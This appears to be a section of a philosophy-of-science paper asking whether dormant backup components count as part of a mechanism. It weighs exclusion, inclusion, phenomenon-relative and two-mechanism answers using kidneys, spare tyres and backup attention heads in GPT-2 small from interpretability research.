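The closest philosophical support for excluding a dormant backup comes from Craver and colleagues, who hold that a component must lie on a productive route between particular events. They compare a mechanism without activities to a stopped clock, which we describe as having parts only because we first imagine it running. Their example of redundancy is a pair of kidneys that normally both work, so they do not say how they would treat an idle part. The clock comparison could even support including the backup, since it also has a role if we imagine the system running without the primary component.

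Some interpretability researchers define mechanisms similarly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a mechanism as the organisation of a model's activations, units or transformations that together produce a particular behaviour. It defines a circuit relative to one fixed computation. B contributes nothing to the intact system's computation, so on the most natural reading B is not in the circuit.

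### The case for inclusion

A mechanism can also explain a capacity, something a system can do whether or not it is doing it now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes mechanisms as explaining "some capacity or behavior of a whole". The backup system has a capacity that the simpler system lacks, because its output would stay on without P. It has this capacity before anything goes wrong, and we cannot explain that capacity without mentioning B.

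Philosophers call such a property a disposition. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and even when it is packed in foam that would prevent it from breaking. We explain its fragility by describing its present structure. B's connections to the input and to P are likewise part of the system's present structure, although P's activity keeps B off.

Theories of biological function offer further support. On a causal-role theory, a part's function is what it contributes to a capacity of the larger system, so B has the function of keeping the output on if P fails. On a selected-effect theory, a part's function is the effect it was selected for. By analogy, a spare tyre has the function of replacing a punctured one because someone put it in the car for that purpose, even if it is never used.

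Garson argues in *Putting History Back into Mechanisms* that mechanisms in the main biological sense have proper functions and can therefore break or fail. His argument is about mechanisms in general, but we can extend it to idle backups. A spare tyre that has gone flat has failed, even if nobody has needed it yet. If the tyre belonged to no mechanism until it was in use, it would be hard to explain what it had failed to be ready for.

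Among theories of constitution, Baumgartner and Casini's comes closest to counting a dormant backup as part of the mechanism. The reasoning that makes both A1 and A2 constituents on their theory also applies to P and B, because someone could force B on, with the input off, without changing P. They apply the theory to the kidneys, not to a dormant part, but it defines constituents by possible causes, so it does not require B ever to have been active.

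### The case for specifying the phenomenon first

Craver and colleagues emphasise that a mechanism is always a mechanism for something. *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain* illustrates this with a car. The engine, accelerator and petrol tank are components of the mechanism that makes the car accelerate. The mud flaps and windscreen wipers are also parts of the car, but they are not components of that mechanism. The wipers presumably belong to the mechanism that keeps the windscreen clear.

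The same reasoning gives B a place in one mechanism but not in another. Let *d* be 1 if someone has disabled P and 0 otherwise. Then P = x AND NOT *d*, while B and the output follow the same rules as before. With x = 1 the values are:

| *d* | P | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

P is enough to explain the upper row, but we need B to explain the lower one. Baumgartner and Casini point out that if a phenomenon is a relation between input and output, it maps the values of one to the values of the other. Intact performance then maps x to the output with *d* fixed at 0, and robust performance maps every combination of x and *d* to the output. These are different phenomena, so they can have different components.

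This answer also reconciles much of what is attractive in the other two, because it excludes B for the mapping with *d* fixed at 0 and includes B for the larger mapping. Even someone who thinks that a component must be active on some occasion can accept B for the larger mapping, because B is active in one of the cases that mapping covers. Craver and colleagues supply the general principle but do not apply it to intact and damaged performance.

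### The case for two mechanisms

Suppose someone knows by heart that seven eights are 56, but could add up eight sevens if she forgot. She has two ways of getting the answer and is using only one, so it would be odd to call the addition an idle part of how she remembers it.

Some latent systems in the brain may work differently from the systems they would replace. According to *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions*, several neuronal systems may sustain the same function, either through similar mechanisms or through different cognitive strategies. If the strategies differ, merging the systems into one mechanism would not describe how anyone performs the task.

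Researchers who study language models sometimes write in the same way. Gong and colleagues say that removing a component can change which circuit carries the behaviour, which implies that the intact model and the damaged one use different circuits. Baumgartner and Casini's view that the two kidneys might belong to different minimal sets could also fit the two-mechanism view, if each set counts as a mechanism. But the two-mechanism view still needs a rule for when two sets of parts make two mechanisms.

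### Five cases

The four answers agree on some backups and disagree on others. The cases below are an unused spare tyre, a latent reading system, two attention heads in GPT-2 small, and a neuron that counteracted the primary component all along. "In" means the part belongs to the mechanism.

| Case | Exclusion | Inclusion | Relative answer | Two mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused spare tyre | Out | In, if someone is there to fit it | In only for finishing a journey after a puncture | In a second mechanism that has never run |
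| Latent reading system | Out until the main system fails | In | In only for reading that survives the failure | A second mechanism for reading |
| Head 10.6, already partly active | In | In | In for both intact and damaged performance | In both |
| Head 11.2, harmful until the name movers are gone | Out for answering correctly | In | In for answering correctly after the loss | In the second only |
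| Neuron that always opposed the primary | Out for answering correctly | Depends on what "robust" means | In for the small change in output, out for correct answers after a loss of signal | In neither as a source of correct answers |

The spare tyre and the latent reading system are the clearest cases of dormancy, and the verdicts on them follow from the definitions. The only complication is that the driver has to fit the tyre, so anyone who counts the tyre as part of the mechanism must also count the driver as part of the system that survives the puncture.

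Head 10.6 is an easy case because it already attends to the right name and slightly supports it in the intact model. Together, the eight backup heads of GPT-2 small supported the answer before anything was removed, although Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant. Most of the practical dispute about these heads is therefore over how large a contribution must be for a head to count as a component, not whether an idle part can be one.

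Head 11.2 is active in the intact model but favours the wrong name. It helps explain why the logit difference isn't larger, but not why the model answers "Mary". Even someone who would exclude dormant backups from the mechanism has to say which phenomenon they are explaining before deciding whether this head belongs. The same is true of the two negative name movers, which Wang and colleagues included in their circuit.

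The neuron that always opposed the primary is the hardest case, because it can make the damage look smaller while making the damaged model worse. Suppose that a primary neuron adds 5 to the margin for the right answer and other components add 2. A counterweight subtracts 0.8 in the intact model and 0.4 once the primary is silent. The margins are:

| | Intact | Primary silent | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
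| With the counterweight | 6.2 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Without it | 7.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

The counterweight contributes to robustness if robustness means a small change after damage, but not if it means performing well after damage, because the model would perform better without it. An experimenter who silenced the primary and then froze the counterweight at −0.8 would see the margin fall from 1.6 to 1.2, and might conclude that the counterweight was a useful backup. But removing the counterweight instead would raise the margin to 2.0.

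Whether a backup belongs to the mechanism also depends on how the primary fails. A counterweight can start to support the correct answer if the primary pushes towards the wrong one instead of just losing its signal. In the Qwen model that Ahmad and colleagues tested, one neuron's contribution, summed over a true statement and its false partner, went from −5.7 to +8.7 as they weakened the primary signal and then reversed it. The neuron therefore belongs to the mechanism for answering correctly under a strong reversal, but not under every loss of signal.

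### Objections to the four answers

If a dormant backup is excluded from the mechanism, which parts count as components changes with ablation. Removing P makes B a component, and restoring P means B is no longer one, although nobody has changed B or its connections. That need not be absurd, since a substitute teacher becomes part of how a lesson is taught only when the regular teacher is ill. But researchers usually want to describe how a model does a task in general, and Craver and colleagues' account is about particular events. They acknowledge that it needs more work before it applies to types of event.

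Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads sometimes move names on ordinary text, so even without ablation they would also join and leave the mechanism from one sentence to the next. A supporter of exclusion could include every head that is active on enough sentences, but would then need to specify how many sentences are enough and which ones count.

A more serious objection is that excluding the backup gives the backup system and the simpler system the same mechanism, even though they respond differently when P is removed. Someone who knew only that mechanism could not predict which system would keep working. A supporter of exclusion can reply that continuing to work without P is a separate phenomenon with its own mechanism, but this reply accepts the relative answer.

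Inclusion is hard to defend because many things could take over from P under some circumstances. An engineer could retrain almost any attention head to copy names, and a surgeon could replace a kidney. Baumgartner and Casini raise a similar problem for theories that count standing conditions as constituents. Such theories would have to include gravity, electromagnetic forces and moderate temperatures in nearly every mechanism, which would make membership almost meaningless. A defender of inclusion needs a principle that includes B but excludes a head that could learn to do B's work.

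The relative answer turns an argument about the word "mechanism" into a choice between questions that experiments can answer. Once researchers agree on the inputs, the failures and the measure of performance, they can establish whether B contributes. But the relative answer does not settle whether to study intact or robust performance, so one could object with some justification that it only renames the dispute. Two researchers who disagreed about whether a head belonged to "the mechanism for indirect object identification" would now disagree about which of these the phrase referred to.

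"Robust performance" is still too vague here. B protects the output against the loss of P but not against the loss of both parts. If a third part C turned on only when P and B were both off, it would belong to the mechanism for surviving that double loss, and each set of failures would define a different phenomenon. The relative answer therefore works only if the researcher specifies a particular failure, such as the loss of the three name movers, or a range of failures.

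The two-mechanism view makes it hard to count mechanisms. In GPT-2 small, the circuit identified by Wang and colleagues contains 15 heads that are neither name movers nor backups. If the backups form a second mechanism with these heads, it shares most of its route with the first. There is also no clear point at which the second mechanism replaces the first, because the backups contribute gradually more as an experimenter weakens the name movers. The view fits a person with two strategies better than it fits a network in which several heads contribute varying amounts to the same task.

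Structural difference alone is also poor evidence for two mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* calls it "phantom specialization" when a search on slightly different inputs returns different members of a set of interchangeable circuits. The paper counts these circuits as one mechanism. Yavuz notes similar results in small networks, where researchers could list every candidate explanation and found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour. A second circuit might therefore be a latent alternative or another description of what the network is already doing.

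### Limits on inclusion

The simplest limit is to require that the backup be part of the system. Baumgartner and Casini observe that such a condition would admit a bicycle's bottom bracket but exclude gravity and the friction of the road. It would also exclude a donor kidney. But it would not exclude any head in a language model, since every head is part of the model.

Requiring a backup to take over without retraining is more useful for transformers than for brains and genomes. An attention head that takes over at once must already have had the connections it needs, while one that takes over only after further training did not have the capacity before. In brains and genomes, even existing parts may take time to respond, so a delay does not show that the capacity is new.

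Many components would still qualify under this limit, because heads other than the documented backups also compensated for the loss of the name movers. A researcher would need to set a minimum size for the compensation, and any such threshold is partly arbitrary, as Wang and colleagues said of their own.

One could also require recruitment to occur within the normal range of inputs. Backup heads that occasionally move names on ordinary text would meet this requirement, but a perfectly dormant backup such as B would not, because it activates only after someone disables P. The requirement would thus rule out the case that distinguishes inclusion from exclusion. A weaker version would let the experimenter intervene on the primary only by giving it values it takes on other normal inputs. This would test whether a backup responds to ordinary variation in the primary, but not whether it could compensate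 for the primary's complete absence.

The work of Ahmad and colleagues suggests requiring that a backup already be coupled to the primary component. B would pass, because its rule refers to P even while P is on. Most of the components they tested were reliably coupled to the primary neurons. Of the 13 that were not, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off, so the boundary would depend partly on how much data the researchers had.

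Coupling to the primary is not enough by itself, because relays are coupled to it too, and their support for the answer falls when the primary's signal falls. A component whose coupling opposes the primary is also not guaranteed to help after a failure, as the counterweight example shows. The limit could also exclude real backups, such as heads 10.1 and 10.6 of GPT-2 small, which showed no reliable coupling when the experimenters swapped the two names.

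A limit based on history would include only parts that were selected or designed as backups, such as the spare tyre. Biologists can often identify a trait's function from its present effects, but Garson argues that they sometimes have to look at the past. For example, if the eyespots on a butterfly's wings both deflected attacks and mimicked predators, only their history could establish which effect was the adaptation and which the by-product. Similarly, if a head copies names in some texts and also replaces missing name movers, training might have shaped it for one of these roles, both or neither.

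This limit gives awkward results for language models. Dropout could select for backups, but nobody has shown that it produced the ones in GPT-2 small, and compensation also occurs in models trained without it. Garson holds that an exact duplicate of a heart, formed by chance, would pump blood but would not have a mechanism for pumping. By the same reasoning, two networks with identical weights could differ in whether they had backups, if only one had acquired its weights through training. That difference would not help an engineer predict what either network will do after losing a head.

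The best conditions for predicting the effect of an ablation are probably unchanged weights, a stated failure and a response that improves performance after that failure. Together, they include B but exclude heads that would need retraining and any counterweight that merely does less harm than before. A threshold is still needed, but these conditions make clear what it should measure.

### How circuit researchers decide

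Wang and colleagues included the backup heads in their circuit, in keeping with their completeness criterion, so in practice they treated the backups as part of the mechanism. But they also remarked that backups complicate the search for complete mechanisms, because the experimenter finds a different structure after removing some components. That remark is closer to the two-mechanism view.

Gong and colleagues come closest to the relative answer, because the question they pose with conditional co-ablation specifies which components have failed. They conclude that an explanation of a self-repairing model should describe how causal responsibility "reorganizes" when its circuit is disrupted, rather than give a single circuit for the intact model. As evidence, they report that ablating the name movers and backups together in GPT-2 small did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual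 effects. Researchers who take this approach can also report the same facts even if they disagree about what "mechanism" means.

Other methods tend to exclude the backup because of how they are designed. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into subcomponents and looks for a small number that can reproduce its output. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) warns that this can leave out redundant parts, and checks for them by ablating each subcomponent twice, once in the full model and once with only the selected subcomponents running. If the ablation does much more damage in the reduced model, something outside the selection can compensate in the full one. In the backup system, removing P stops the output of a circuit that contains only P, but not the output of the full system. The comparison shows that the selection is missing a part but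 doesn't identify which one.

The check found many missing attention subcomponents in a toy model built to contain redundancy. In a case study on the programming libraries numpy and pandas, the decomposition seemed to capture all the relevant computation. Another case study, on CSS, found preliminary evidence of redundant mechanisms outside the selection.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) instead looks for a second circuit, which fits the two-mechanism view. For each model, the researchers found the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness score of at least 0.85. They then deleted its connections and repeated the search on the rest of the model, but found no strong, compact backup circuit. They acknowledge that a backup might be spread over many more connections, or might appear only with different data or a different measure of performance. The design would probably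 also miss backups like those in GPT-2 small. These depend on many of the same earlier heads as the name movers, so deleting the whole original circuit would cut off the signals they need.
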